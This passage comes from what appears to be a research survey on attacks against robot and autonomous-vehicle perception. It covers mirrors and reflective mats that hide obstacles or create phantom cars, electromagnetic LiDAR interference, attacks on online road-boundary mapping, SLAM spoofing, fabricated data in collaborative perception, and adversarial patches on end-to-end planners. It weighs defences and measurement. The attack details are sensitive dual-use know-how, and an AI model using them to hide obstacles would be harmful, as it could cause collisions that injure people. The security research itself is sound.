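A mirror can hide an obstacle without any electronics. When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits another surface and returns by the same route, the LiDAR still assumes that it travelled in a straight line. The measured distance is

$$d = d_1 + d_2,$$

where $d_1$ is the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and $d_2$ is the distance from the mirror to the other surface. The LiDAR places the point at that distance in the direction of the original beam, which is behind the mirror.

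Suppose a LiDAR is 2.2 metres above a flat road, and one of its beams hits an upright mirror 5 metres away, at a point 40 centimetres above the ground. The beam has fallen 1.8 metres over those 5 metres, so it will fall the remaining 40 centimetres over the next 1.1 metres. The reflected beam therefore hits the road 1.1 metres in front of the mirror, but the LiDAR places the point 1.1 metres behind the mirror, where the beam would have landed on an empty road.

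Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used a mirror to hide a traffic cone from a LiDAR. The cone was 50 centimetres tall and stood four metres in front of a parked car with a 128-channel Ouster LiDAR on its roof. The mirror, 60 by 40 centimetres, blocked the LiDAR's view of the cone. The team turned the mirror to 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees and recorded two 10-second runs at each angle, roughly 800 scans in total. Without the mirror, the cone always appeared as a compact cluster of points. With the mirror, the cluster vanished at every angle, and Autoware's occupancy grid showed free space where the cone stood.

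The team's main explanation is that the mirror directed the beams onto the road and Autoware accepted the reflected points as continuous ground. The paper also describes beams that never return. The picture of the grid doesn't show which effect was responsible, because a map that treats unmeasured cells as free would look the same. The difference matters for a robot whose map keeps unknown space separate, since the map would still show false ground as free but might not show a gap that way.

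The car was stationary in all the removal trials, so they don't show how long the cone would stay hidden during an approach. A roof-mounted LiDAR's line of sight to the cone gets steeper as the car approaches, so it might detect the top of the cone over the mirror. The team also didn't test removal in autonomous mode, so there is no evidence of how the car would have driven. All the physical tests used one family of LiDAR in clear, dry weather.

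Another limitation is that the mirror is itself an obstacle, so a car that drove into the false free space would hit the glass before it reached the cone. The experiment shows that a LiDAR-based map can mark occupied space as free, but an attacker who wanted to cause a collision could leave out the cone. The mirror also blocks the cone from a camera mounted near the LiDAR, so the camera would have to detect the mirror instead. A robot indoors could have the same problem without an attacker, for instance in front of a mirrored wardrobe.

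### Mirrors that create phantom cars

Yahia and colleagues also used mirrors to create false obstacles, this time testing the car in autonomous mode. They mounted 30-centimetre square mirror tiles at the edge of an intersection so that they reflected other surfaces into the LiDAR's view. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object behind the mirrors. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, which rose to 74% with six.

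The team then let Autoware drive a Kia Soul towards the six-tile array at 8 km/h. The car stopped for the phantom at each of the three mirror angles tested. At 30 degrees, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres, and the car braked abruptly. The car stopped partway through the turn at 45 degrees and before the turn at 60 degrees.

No collision occurred on the test site. In a simulation, a following vehicle hit the car from behind after each phantom stop, including a stop from just over 25 km/h in about a second. The simulated follower used simple rules and reacted late, so the result shows such a collision is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. The physical tests are stronger evidence for false obstacles than for false free space, because the phantoms changed how the car drove.

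### Mats that look like a car's shadow

Missing returns can also create a false obstacle. A real car blocks the laser from reaching the ground behind it and leaves an empty "shadow" in the point cloud. Kobayashi and colleagues laid a flat reflective sheet on the road, which sent the pulses away from the LiDAR and left a similar gap. Detectors then reported a nonexistent car.

Kobayashi and colleagues trace the error to training data. Of the 28,242 cars labelled in the KITTI dataset, 332 have no LiDAR points and about 10% have ten or fewer. A network trained on such examples can learn to report a car from the shape of a gap. In physical tests, PointPillars reported the false car up to 100% of the time at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres. The attack worked on models trained with KITTI, and the researchers caution that models trained on datasets with different labelling rules may be less susceptible.

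Yahia and colleagues call this a removal attack, which is accurate for the ground points, but for the planner it adds an obstacle. One system could respond to the same gap by adding a car, another by marking the space as unknown, and a third by treating the road as clear.

### Interference with the electronics

An attacker can also disturb a LiDAR's circuits with electromagnetic signals. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can remove points. A strong signal can overwhelm the receiver so that it no longer detects the true pulse. The signal can also disturb the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own condition. In one test, a temperature reading that should have been about 40°C fluctuated between −200°C and 150°C. The researchers concluded that the LiDAR's fault protection then treated its points as invalid, which blinded the LiDAR.

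The interference removed points on all five LiDARs tested, but it could erase the whole point cloud on only two. Jin and colleagues count points as removed if they disappear or if they move by more than a metre on average, so the results combine two effects that would change a map differently. In simulated tests with smaller distance errors, of up to 10 centimetres, five object detectors kept more than 92% of their normal average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections.

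The attack needs less precise aiming than a laser but has a much shorter range, at most 5.5 metres in the team's tests. In other trials, the target vehicle moved at less than 10 km/h. The detector missed the attacker's car in 87.2% of 500 scans when the attacker followed the target closely, and in 83.5% of 200 scans when the attacker was parked at the roadside. These trials don't show that the attack could hide an obstacle far enough ahead to cause a crash at higher speeds.

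The signals also shut down two of the LiDARs at distances of up to half a metre, and both stayed off until someone restarted them. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial autonomous vehicle, so it is unclear whether one would stop in response to the shutdown or the impossible temperature readings. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes how attackers can also use LiDAR errors to mislead a vehicle about its own position.

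## Can false free space come from a map or from another vehicle?

A robot can drive into false free space even when its LiDAR measures every obstacle correctly. Its planner may also rely on a map of the road's edges, an estimate of the robot's own position, or data from other vehicles. An attacker who corrupts any of these can make dangerous ground look free.

### Losing the edge of the road

LiDAR is poor at detecting the edge of a road because it may not register a painted line or a low kerb as an obstacle. Some newer driving systems instead use online map construction, in which a neural network takes images from cameras around the car and draws road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings as lines on a top-down map. If the network omits a boundary or draws it too far out, the system can mistake a verge or ditch for drivable space.

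*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that networks that map the road as a vehicle drives tend to draw its two sides alike. At a fork, where one boundary curves away and the other runs straight, the network may draw two straight lines. VectorMapNet drew 60 of 100 asymmetric scenes as symmetric, but only 7 of 100 symmetric scenes as asymmetric. The bias was weaker in MapTR, where the figures were 31 and 19.

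The training data probably contributes to the error, since only about a quarter of the frames were asymmetric. Each line the networks predict also influences the others, so if something hides the bend, the straight boundary opposite can determine the result. In one test, a passing vehicle caused the error just by blocking the view of the bend.

The team deliberately caused the same error with a bright light or a printed patch at the roadside. One version straightens a bend so that the side road disappears. The other, called "early turn", moves the predicted boundary outwards so that the planner starts turning too soon. The table shows the results for MapTR and a conventional path planner on 100 asymmetric frames from the nuScenes dataset.

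| Attack and measure | No attack | Light | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening: average precision for boundaries | 48.9% | 39.9% | 39.0% |
| Straightening: frames with an unreachable goal | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| Early turn: average precision for boundaries | 48.9% | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| Early turn: frames with a path across a real boundary | 10% | 27% | 21% |

Straightening did more damage to the map, but it mainly hid a road that the car could have used. The early-turn attack, by contrast, creates false free space. It nearly tripled the share of unsafe paths while barely lowering the map's precision, so precision is a poor measure of how dangerous a mapping error is.

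Much of the light's effect didn't depend on optimisation. Choosing its position by random sampling produced an unsafe path in 22% of frames, compared with 27% for the full method. The patch needed more optimisation, as random sampling produced an unsafe path in only 11% of frames.

Lou and colleagues also tested eight real scenes with a camera-equipped car. The straightening attack worked in all eight with the light and in seven with the patch, although the network made the same error in one scene without any attack. The early-turn attack worked in three scenes with the light and two with the patch. The team ran MapTR on the recorded images but did not use the resulting maps to steer the car, so these tests show mapping errors but not unsafe driving.

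The effect also faded once the car had passed the light or patch. Lou and colleagues warn that it could last longer if the car uploaded its faulty map to a shared one, but they did not test this.

### Shadows and wet roads

An attacker may be able to use ordinary-looking changes to the road, such as shadows and wet patches, instead of a conspicuous light or patch. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRAGE, a method for finding such changes that make MapTR fail. MIRAGE uses an image generator trained on driving scenes. It makes small changes to the generator's internal description of a scene while keeping the road layout fixed, and uses MapTR's gradients to choose changes that make boundaries disappear from MapTR's map.

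Across 100 scenes, the average number of detected boundaries fell from 8.14 to 3.44, a drop of 57.7%. The planner's path crossed a boundary from MapTR's original output in 52% of scenes, and in 33% it stopped early or deviated sharply from its original path. Wang and colleagues report that the attack corrupted 96% of planned paths, but they counted a path as corrupted whenever its calculated cost went up. The roadside patch scored 95% on the same measure, although it removed only 19% of the boundaries.

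Some of this danger exists without an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the planner left the road in 24% to 28% of the unaltered scenes where MapTR did worst. MIRAGE makes this weakness more common, and simple image filters don't remove it. Median filtering, which smooths out isolated pixel changes, restored 81% of the boundaries lost to an ordinary pixel attack but only 36% of those lost to MIRAGE.

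The method can also add false boundaries, 1.88 per scene on average, and these led to false stops in 33% of scenes.

It is much less clear that an attacker could reproduce the images on a real road. The method alters six camera views at once without requiring a shadow in one view to line up with the same shadow in the next. In a physical test, two team members chalked rough outlines of the generated patterns onto a private road. The chalk made MapTR lose the central lane divider, but both road boundaries stayed in place. A missing divider could send a car into oncoming traffic, but this single test doesn't show that chalk can make land beyond the road look drivable.

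### The right map in the wrong place

A perfect map is still dangerous if the robot's position estimate is wrong. Suppose a robot drives down the middle of a corridor with 0.3 metres of clearance on each side, but its estimate places it 0.5 metres too far left. The map then shows 0.8 metres of free space to the robot's right, when there are really 0.3. The planner steers right to get back to the middle, and the robot hits the wall after moving 0.3 metres to the right.

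A sudden error of this size should be easy to notice, because it would place the robot's left side 0.2 metres inside the other wall. A gradual error is harder to catch because the robot keeps correcting slightly to the right, so the map still shows it in the middle of the corridor when the error reaches 0.3 metres and the robot touches the wall.

Live sensor data can prevent this collision. The software uses the same wrong position to place both the robot and its LiDAR points, so the points from the wall are still 0.3 metres from the robot. A planner that adds these points to its map will keep away from the wall. The error is more dangerous when a hazard appears only in the stored map, such as a lane line or a staircase that the LiDAR beam passes over.

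Robots often locate themselves by scan matching. The software looks for the position and heading $T$ at which the points $p_i$ of the latest scan fit best against a map or earlier scans:

$$\min_T \sum_i e(Tp_i)^2,$$

where $e$ is the distance from a point to its nearest match. In a long, bare corridor, the walls fix the robot's sideways position well, but sliding the whole scan forwards or backwards barely changes the sum. A door frame or an end wall may be all that fixes the robot's position along the corridor. If an attacker removes or overwrites those points, the estimate can slide.

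Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, used this principle to predict where laser interference would do the most damage. Open areas were the most vulnerable, because their useful features lie in a few directions and one attack can cover most of them. Among buildings, the remaining features usually keep the estimate accurate. Removing points there in simulation led to average errors of less than 0.5 metres, some of which was probably the algorithms' ordinary error.

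The team then attacked a real ground vehicle and measured how far its estimated path departed from the normal one. Removing points caused errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on which of three localisation algorithms the vehicle used, and injecting false points caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. A car needs to drift only 0.29 metres to touch the lane line on a local road, according to earlier work the team cites.

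The team measured these errors under conditions that favoured the attacker. The vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone, without inertial sensors or satellite positioning, and the team limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which gave it fewer features to match. The errors are in the vehicle's estimate of its position, so they don't show where a self-driving vehicle would have gone.

A newer attack, described in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), depends much less on open surroundings. Its false points form a flat wall or a corner, which pulls the match consistently in one direction. The false wall also moves between scans, so the errors build up. In simulations on a university campus, the attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres, the team's threshold for success, in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall.

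In real indoor tests, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three algorithms, two of which also use inertial data. However, the 100 trials per test were repeated computer runs on the same recorded sensor data, not separate drives. The algorithms failed consistently on those recordings, but the tests don't measure how often the attack would work in other buildings. The LiDAR was also an older model, and Nagata and colleagues (2026) expect the attack to be weaker against newer LiDARs that randomise their timing or use pulse fingerprinting.

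The same team proposes a defence that compares the speed and direction estimated by scan matching with those from inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect. If the two disagree too much, the robot temporarily navigates by the inertial sensors. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the detector caught 97% of the errors. But the tests involved large, abrupt errors. In the corridor, a drift of one centimetre per second would bring the robot to the wall in 30 seconds, and such a small speed difference could be hard to distinguish from normal sensor error.

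### False data from another vehicle

In collaborative perception, connected vehicles share sensor data to detect obstacles that one of them cannot observe, such as a car behind a lorry. They may exchange raw point clouds, lists of detected objects, or feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes partway through processing a scan. Encryption doesn't stop a vehicle in the group from sending false data, because its messages carry a valid identity.

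Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that a vehicle sharing fabricated data can make a real car disappear from another vehicle's detections. The attack succeeded in 87.3% of 300 simulated scenarios when the vehicles shared point clouds, and in 99.3% when they shared feature maps. It almost never worked when they shared lists of objects, because one honest vehicle's report was enough to keep the car on the list.

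Omitting the car from the attacker's own point cloud worked only 5% of the time, because the other vehicles still supplied points from the car. The successful attack added false points that kept the detector from recognising the car. The car's true points often remained in the combined data, so this is mainly a detection failure like those described earlier for LiDAR.

The team also replayed test-track recordings of one car merging into another's path. The attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 frames. It failed in the last five, but that was too late, and Baidu's Apollo driving software reported a collision.

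### Checking each other's maps

Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), which uses the points that the detector ignores. Each vehicle divides the area around it into free, occupied and unknown regions and sends this map to the others. A region is free if the vehicle's LiDAR has measured only ground there.

Each vehicle first looks for places that one map marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps, trusting its own where they conflict, and compares the result with the list of detected objects. A detected object in free space may be fake. An occupied region on the road with no detected object may contain a car that an attacker has hidden. This second check can therefore reveal false free space even if the attacker's map matches its false data.

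The maps must describe the same moment, because a moving car would otherwise appear in two places. CAD therefore estimates each object's motion and uses it to place all objects where they would be at a common time. When the data had timing errors, this step raised the detection rate for missing objects from 15% to 40%. These rates also count objects missed through ordinary detection failures, many of which were too far away for the maps to cover.

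Zhang and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5% with less than 3% false positives, but their detection rates for simulated removal attacks are lower, at 81% for shared point clouds and 84% for shared feature maps. CAD can detect an attack only if at least one honest vehicle can see the affected area. Honest vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim in the simulated scenarios, but a real road may have fewer connected cars.

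An attacker can also use the shared maps to find areas that nobody can check. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, trained a network to find these areas and predict when to attack. Against the resulting attacks, CAD's success fell from 83.5% to 32.0% for fake objects, but only from 90.1% to 78.2% for removed objects. The maps help more with creating false obstacles than false free space because an attacker can place a fake car wherever nobody has a view, but can't choose where a real car is.

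### Moving a car by half a metre

An attacker can avoid contradictions by slightly shifting a real car's apparent position instead of hiding the car. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes such an attack, called PosePert, which alters a shared feature map so that a nearby car appears up to half a metre from its true position.

If an attack shifts the reported position of a four-metre-long car sideways by half a metre, a two-square-metre strip of the car lies outside its reported outline. That strip is false free space, but CAD would not raise an alarm because it ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. Other defences compare whole feature maps, and the attack changes less than 0.3% of the map.

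Small shifts can also cause larger errors in predicted motion. If a car appears to move half a metre sideways over three frames at ten frames a second, its apparent sideways speed is about 1.7 metres per second. Software that projects this motion two seconds ahead will predict that the car moves another 3.3 metres, roughly a lane's width.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the attack in the CARLA simulator, with the victim car driving on its own perception. When they moved a car in the next lane towards the victim, the victim braked without cause in 9 of 12 runs. To create false free space, they moved a stopped car that partly blocked the lane outwards. In 4 of 10 runs, this delayed the victim's braking from 2.6 seconds before a collision to less than 1.5 seconds. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. Under the braking assumptions used earlier,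 a car at that speed needs about one second to spare, so some of the delayed stops may still have been safe.

Earlier defences caught at most about 13% of the attacks in tests on recorded traffic, with thresholds that gave a 5% false-alarm rate. Several did little better than chance. The team's defence, PoseGuard, caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated data and 49% to 53% in real-world data at the same false-alarm rate. These tests used the version of the attack that moves a car towards the victim, but PoseGuard also detected the attack in all 22 CARLA runs.

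PoseGuard focuses on objects that could affect the car's planned path. If an object's position in the shared result differs from its position according to the car's own sensors, PoseGuard compares the vehicles' feature maps around that object alone. This makes a small change much easier to detect than in a comparison of the whole map.

PoseGuard mainly detects amplification. To outweigh the features from honest vehicles, the attacker multiplies the false ones, usually by two or three, which makes them unusually strong. An attacker who knows this can leave them at normal strength. The table compares the amplified and unamplified attacks in single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. An attack succeeded if the detected outline overlapped the attacker's intended one with an IoU above 0.5.

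| Perception model and data | Normal strength: success | Normal strength: caught | Full attack: success | Full attack: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 42% | 9% | 75% | 96% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 68% | 15% | 94% | 99% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 62% | 10% | 93% | 98% |
| AttFusion, real-world | 58% | 9% | 76% | 81% |

The success rates are somewhat inflated because the smallest shifts can meet the success criterion without any attack. But the weaker version still moved many cars and mostly went undetected, so PoseGuard's published detection rates probably overstate its protection against an adaptive attacker.

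A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a system that checks ten frames a second. If every frame needed a check, the system would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. PoseGuard avoids many of these by skipping objects on which the shared data and the car's own sensors agree.

Zhang and colleagues also consider having a car ignore shared data wherever its own sensors are good enough. This could protect it from a false shift in the position of a stopped car directly ahead. They note that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this without losing warnings about vehicles the car's own sensors cannot detect.

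## When does a false free-space error end in a collision?

A false free-space error causes a collision only if the planned path runs through the false free space, the vehicle's other sensors and tracking software fail to correct the error, and it lasts until the vehicle is too close to stop. Even then, a person or a separate safety system may intervene.

Any of these conditions can prevent the robot in the corridor from hitting the chair. If its path runs along the opposite wall, hiding the chair makes no difference. If the chair disappears from the map at four metres but reappears at two, the robot still has room to stop. If the LiDAR misses the chair but a depth camera marks its cells as occupied, the planner may route the robot around it.

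### Why multiplying probabilities can mislead

Suppose an attacker hides an obstacle from a car's LiDAR. The probabilities below are invented.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The planned path runs through the obstacle | 0.5 |
| The camera misses the obstacle too | 0.1 |
| The error lasts until the car is too close to stop | 0.4 |
| The emergency brake also fails to respond | 0.1 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.002, or one crash in 500 attempts. This is correct only if each one is the probability of its condition given that all the earlier conditions hold. Component tests usually measure each part's average failure rate, which can be very different from that conditional probability if the failures share a cause.

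Say the emergency brake relies on a camera too, and both systems work badly in the dark. One scene in ten is dark, and there each system fails 91% of the time. In all other scenes, each fails 1% of the time. Both still have an average failure rate of 10%, but the chance that they fail together is

$$0.1 \times 0.91^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.083,$$

instead of 0.01. The risk of a crash rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 60. Adding a third system with the same weakness would only lower the chance of a joint failure from 8.3% to 7.5%.

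An attacker can also wait until dark, which raises the risk to about 1 in 6. Because attackers choose the conditions, average failure rates are poor predictors of the risk from deliberate attacks. Some attacks can also succeed on any of many trips. If a mirror left in a warehouse aisle causes a crash on one trip in 500, the chance of at least one crash in 200 independent trips is 33%.

A human supervisor may not be an independent safeguard either. Drivers tend to pay less attention to a system that nearly always works, as illustrated by the Williston crash, in which the driver relied too much on automation.

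### From a laser to a collision

*SoK* maps these dependencies in an error-propagation graph, based on 121 papers about attacks on cars, ground robots and drones. Each node is a physical attack, an error in part of the system, or a consequence such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. The nodes also record how precisely the attacker controls the error, how consistently it persists from frame to frame, and how close it is to the vehicle.

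For LiDAR object removal, the path has four steps:

1. The attacker's laser makes the LiDAR detector miss an obstacle.
2. If LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion, the combined result misses the obstacle too.
3. If the obstacle is close to the moving vehicle and stays missing in nearly every frame, the planner makes an unsafe plan.
4. The vehicle hits the obstacle.

The low-speed crash into an inflatable car, described earlier, fits this path because the vehicle didn't check its LiDAR detections against a camera. The path depends on the planner using a list of detected objects rather than an occupancy grid.

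Two experts built each graph separately and then resolved their differences. In a later review by 15 researchers, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. That is a limitation here because the graph shows which conditions a collision requires but not how likely they are.

### What blocks attacks in practice

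Sensor fusion is a major obstacle for an attack on a single sensor, but researchers have rarely tested attacks against it. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, only four were tested on a system with sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how well they would work on vehicles that combine several sensors. Fusion may not stop every attack, though, because researchers have designed physical objects that both cameras and LiDAR miss.

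Persistence matters more for hiding an obstacle than for inventing one, because tracking software keeps an obstacle on its list despite an occasional missed detection. If frames are independent, an attack that works on 90% of them has only a 35% chance of working on ten in a row. A single detection in those ten frames may be enough to keep the obstacle on the list.

Attacks also tend to get harder at close range, where they matter most. A nearby obstacle returns more laser points and fills more of the image. In one experiment cited in the survey, an attack hid an object from LiDAR detection at five metres, but the effect weakened as the object came closer.

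Some attacks also require information that an outsider is unlikely to have. For example, one attack distorts a car's LiDAR data with false satellite-positioning signals, but the attacker needs the car's own LiDAR scan to calculate those signals.

Real driving software can also block an attack that works on a research model. Researchers have attacked a neural motion predictor that is used in Baidu's Apollo. But Apollo uses it only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on lane information. Apollo may also skip prediction for objects that are barely moving, so an attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could have no effect.

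### Small errors that grow

Later stages of the software can also make an error worse. In a test on recorded driving data, *SoK* switched a nearby object's label from "car" to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker had dropped the car and started a new track for the motorcycle. The new track was too short for the software to predict its motion, so the real car had no predicted path even though the software still detected it.

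In another test, the team delayed the LiDAR data by one second while the camera data arrived on time. The fusion network then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Combining the sensors created a weakness, because the network processed their data as if it had been captured at the same moment.

Object detection, motion prediction and planning may all use the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so if that estimate is wrong, agreement between them is little evidence that they are correct. In one example, an error of less than a metre made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. These tests show that such failures are possible, but none of them used a moving vehicle.

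### Cars, warehouse robots and home robots

According to the survey, self-driving cars rely heavily on sensor fusion because they must locate themselves to within a lane. They also track other road users and predict their movements. Ground robots generally focus more on locating themselves in real time and avoiding nearby obstacles.

The table gives a typical arrangement for each kind of machine, though designs vary widely. The speeds are examples, and the stopping distances use the delays and braking rates assumed earlier for the car and the indoor robot.

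| | Car | Warehouse robot | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 60 km/h | 1.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Stopping distance | 31 m | 1.6 m | 0.14 m |
| Main sensors | Cameras, often with radar or LiDAR | LiDAR, often with depth cameras | A small LiDAR or a camera |
| Backup | A driver or separate emergency braking | A safety scanner that can stop the motors | A contact bumper and downward-facing drop sensors |

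An attack has to keep the obstacle hidden when the car is about 31 metres away to cause a collision at this speed. The home robot can still stop if the obstacle reappears 15 centimetres away. An attack on a slow robot therefore has to work at short range, where the obstacle is hardest to hide. If the attack succeeds, the robot will probably just bump into the obstacle.

A backup matters more on a warehouse robot, which can be heavy enough to injure someone even at walking pace. A safety scanner is a strong safeguard if it works independently of the navigation system. If the same scanner also supplies the navigation map, one mirror could mislead both the safety system and the navigation system. A scanner with a horizontal beam can also miss the edge of a loading dock.

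### Choosing the worst plausible error

A planner may handle typical perception errors but fail when an error of the same size occurs in the wrong place. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a model to imitate the mistakes of three camera-based object detectors. The model learned to miss objects, report ones that weren't there, and misjudge objects' position or speed.

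The team then searched for errors that would make a planner choose a path leading to a collision. To keep the errors plausible and close to the model's typical output, they let each of the model's internal variables move by at most one standard deviation in the narrow search and three in the wide search. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path hit something within three seconds.

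| Detector imitated | Typical errors | Narrow search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

BEVFormer had the largest relative increase in collision rate, at 85%. This was a rise of 2.84 percentage points, and the search found no collision in about 94% of scenes. The errors behind the successful attacks were no larger overall than DETR3D's real errors, so a detector's average accuracy can't show whether its mistakes are safe.

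The search mostly made the planner accelerate or brake at the wrong moment, for example in stationary traffic. But the test doesn't measure how often false free space causes collisions, because the search also included false and misplaced objects. The test also used recorded scenes and one simple planner, trained to imitate human drivers. Other road users couldn't react to the car, and the car couldn't correct its plan as new images arrived.

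### Planners without a free-space map

An end-to-end driving system uses one trained network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. It may not produce a map that labels space as free or occupied. In that case, an attacker only needs to make the system select a path that runs into an obstacle, without having to hide the obstacle.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. Each planner converts camera images into internal features, uses them to score the candidates, and picks the highest-scoring path. If a safe path scores 2.1 and an unsafe one 1.9, the attacker only has to shift the difference by slightly more than 0.2 to make the planner pick the unsafe path. None of the planners checks the chosen path against measured obstacle positions.

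The digital attack changed only the front camera's image, by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. It was optimized to make the planner choose paths that drifted sideways, braked suddenly, or went far forward without steering around anything. In a separate test, the team digitally added a patch to vehicles in the images. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the planner was at fault for a collision.

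| Planner | No attack | Digital attack | Patch test: no patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The damage depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Another attack was designed only to disrupt the network's internal image features, and DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0%. How much an attack distorts perception is therefore a poor predictor of how dangerous it is.

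GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also score each path for collision risk and for staying on the drivable area. These scores didn't protect them from the digital attack, probably because the scoring uses the same corrupted features as the rest of the planner.

These results are for an attacker who knows the model's internals. Other road users in the benchmark don't react, and the patches were never tested on a real vehicle. A moving car keeps choosing new paths, so one bad choice might do no harm if the next is safe.

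In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which errors affected the car's later motion. They ran two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator and attacked only the camera images. Blurring every eleventh frame, or about two a second, cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 36. Under the scoring rules, that corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles. Brief errors can therefore cause a collision even when the other sensors still work.

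Interfuser also has a safety controller, and its score fell only from 74 to 70 under the same attack. But without any attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. An attack that blurred every frame reduced its score to 1.5 despite the controller.

The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only one route and some results are erratic. Transfuser kept a perfect score when simulated medium-strength electromagnetic interference affected every fourth frame, but scored only 21.6 when the interference affected every eleventh. The timing of an error may matter more than how often it occurs.

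An attacker who drives ahead of the victim can adjust the timing of the attack. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a screen on the attacker's vehicle that shows patterns to steer a camera-driven car behind it. A rear-facing camera monitors the victim's response, and software changes the pattern to suit. The attack worked in simulation and on a small model car. The attacker tries to lead the victim to a chosen destination while both vehicles obey traffic rules, so a system that checks only for imminent collisions might not detect the attack.

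### What happened on commercial cars

Tests on traffic-sign recognition show how much an attack's effect can change outside the laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent car models by driving them past STOP and speed-limit signs with adversarial patches on them. The patches were made with three published attack methods that had already worked on recognition models other than the ones used to design them.

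Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the STOP sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successful combinations used a method with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, so laboratory results can also understate the danger to a particular product.

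Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains much of the gap. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after it disappeared, even if it had been visible for only one second. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. When they took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from an apparent 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

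But memory can't be the whole explanation. The car without this long-term memory resisted all six attacks on its STOP-sign recognition, while the car that failed twice had it. The tests also took place in sunshine at 5 mph, and three runs per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time.

The results are a good reason to doubt that an attack on a research model will work on a commercial vehicle. They are less informative about free-space detection, because most of the cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, but false "free" readings can erase an obstacle from an occupancy grid.

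### Have criminals used these attacks?

A brief news search in December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone maliciously creating false free space on a public road or in a workplace. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because investigators could mistake an attack for an ordinary sensor failure, and a company may have little reason to publicise an incident in its own warehouse.

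The search did find much simpler deliberate interference. A man in Denver has repeatedly trapped Waymo robotaxis behind traffic cones and thrown eggs at them, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the incidents began in September, when the service launched there, and that police were unsure whether they could charge him. The cones were real obstacles, so the trap did not require a perception error.

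## How are false free-space errors measured?

Because there are no confirmed attacks to count, researchers have to estimate the danger from tests. The results depend heavily on which errors they count and how hard they try to cause them.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a map has 10,000 cells, of which 6,000 are free and 4,000 are occupied. Model A labels 300 of the occupied cells as free, and Model B labels 286 of the free cells as occupied. Both models label their remaining cells correctly.

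The free-space IoU, the overlap of predicted and true free space divided by their combined area, is almost identical for the two models:

$$\text{A: }\frac{6{,}000}{6{,}000+300}\approx 0.952, \qquad \text{B: }\frac{5{,}714}{6{,}000}\approx 0.952.$$

Models can be compared by two error rates. The false-free rate is the share of occupied cells that a model labels free, and the false-obstacle rate is the share of free cells that it labels occupied.

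| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Free-space IoU | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Occupied-space IoU | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| mIoU (average of the two) | 0.939 | 0.943 |
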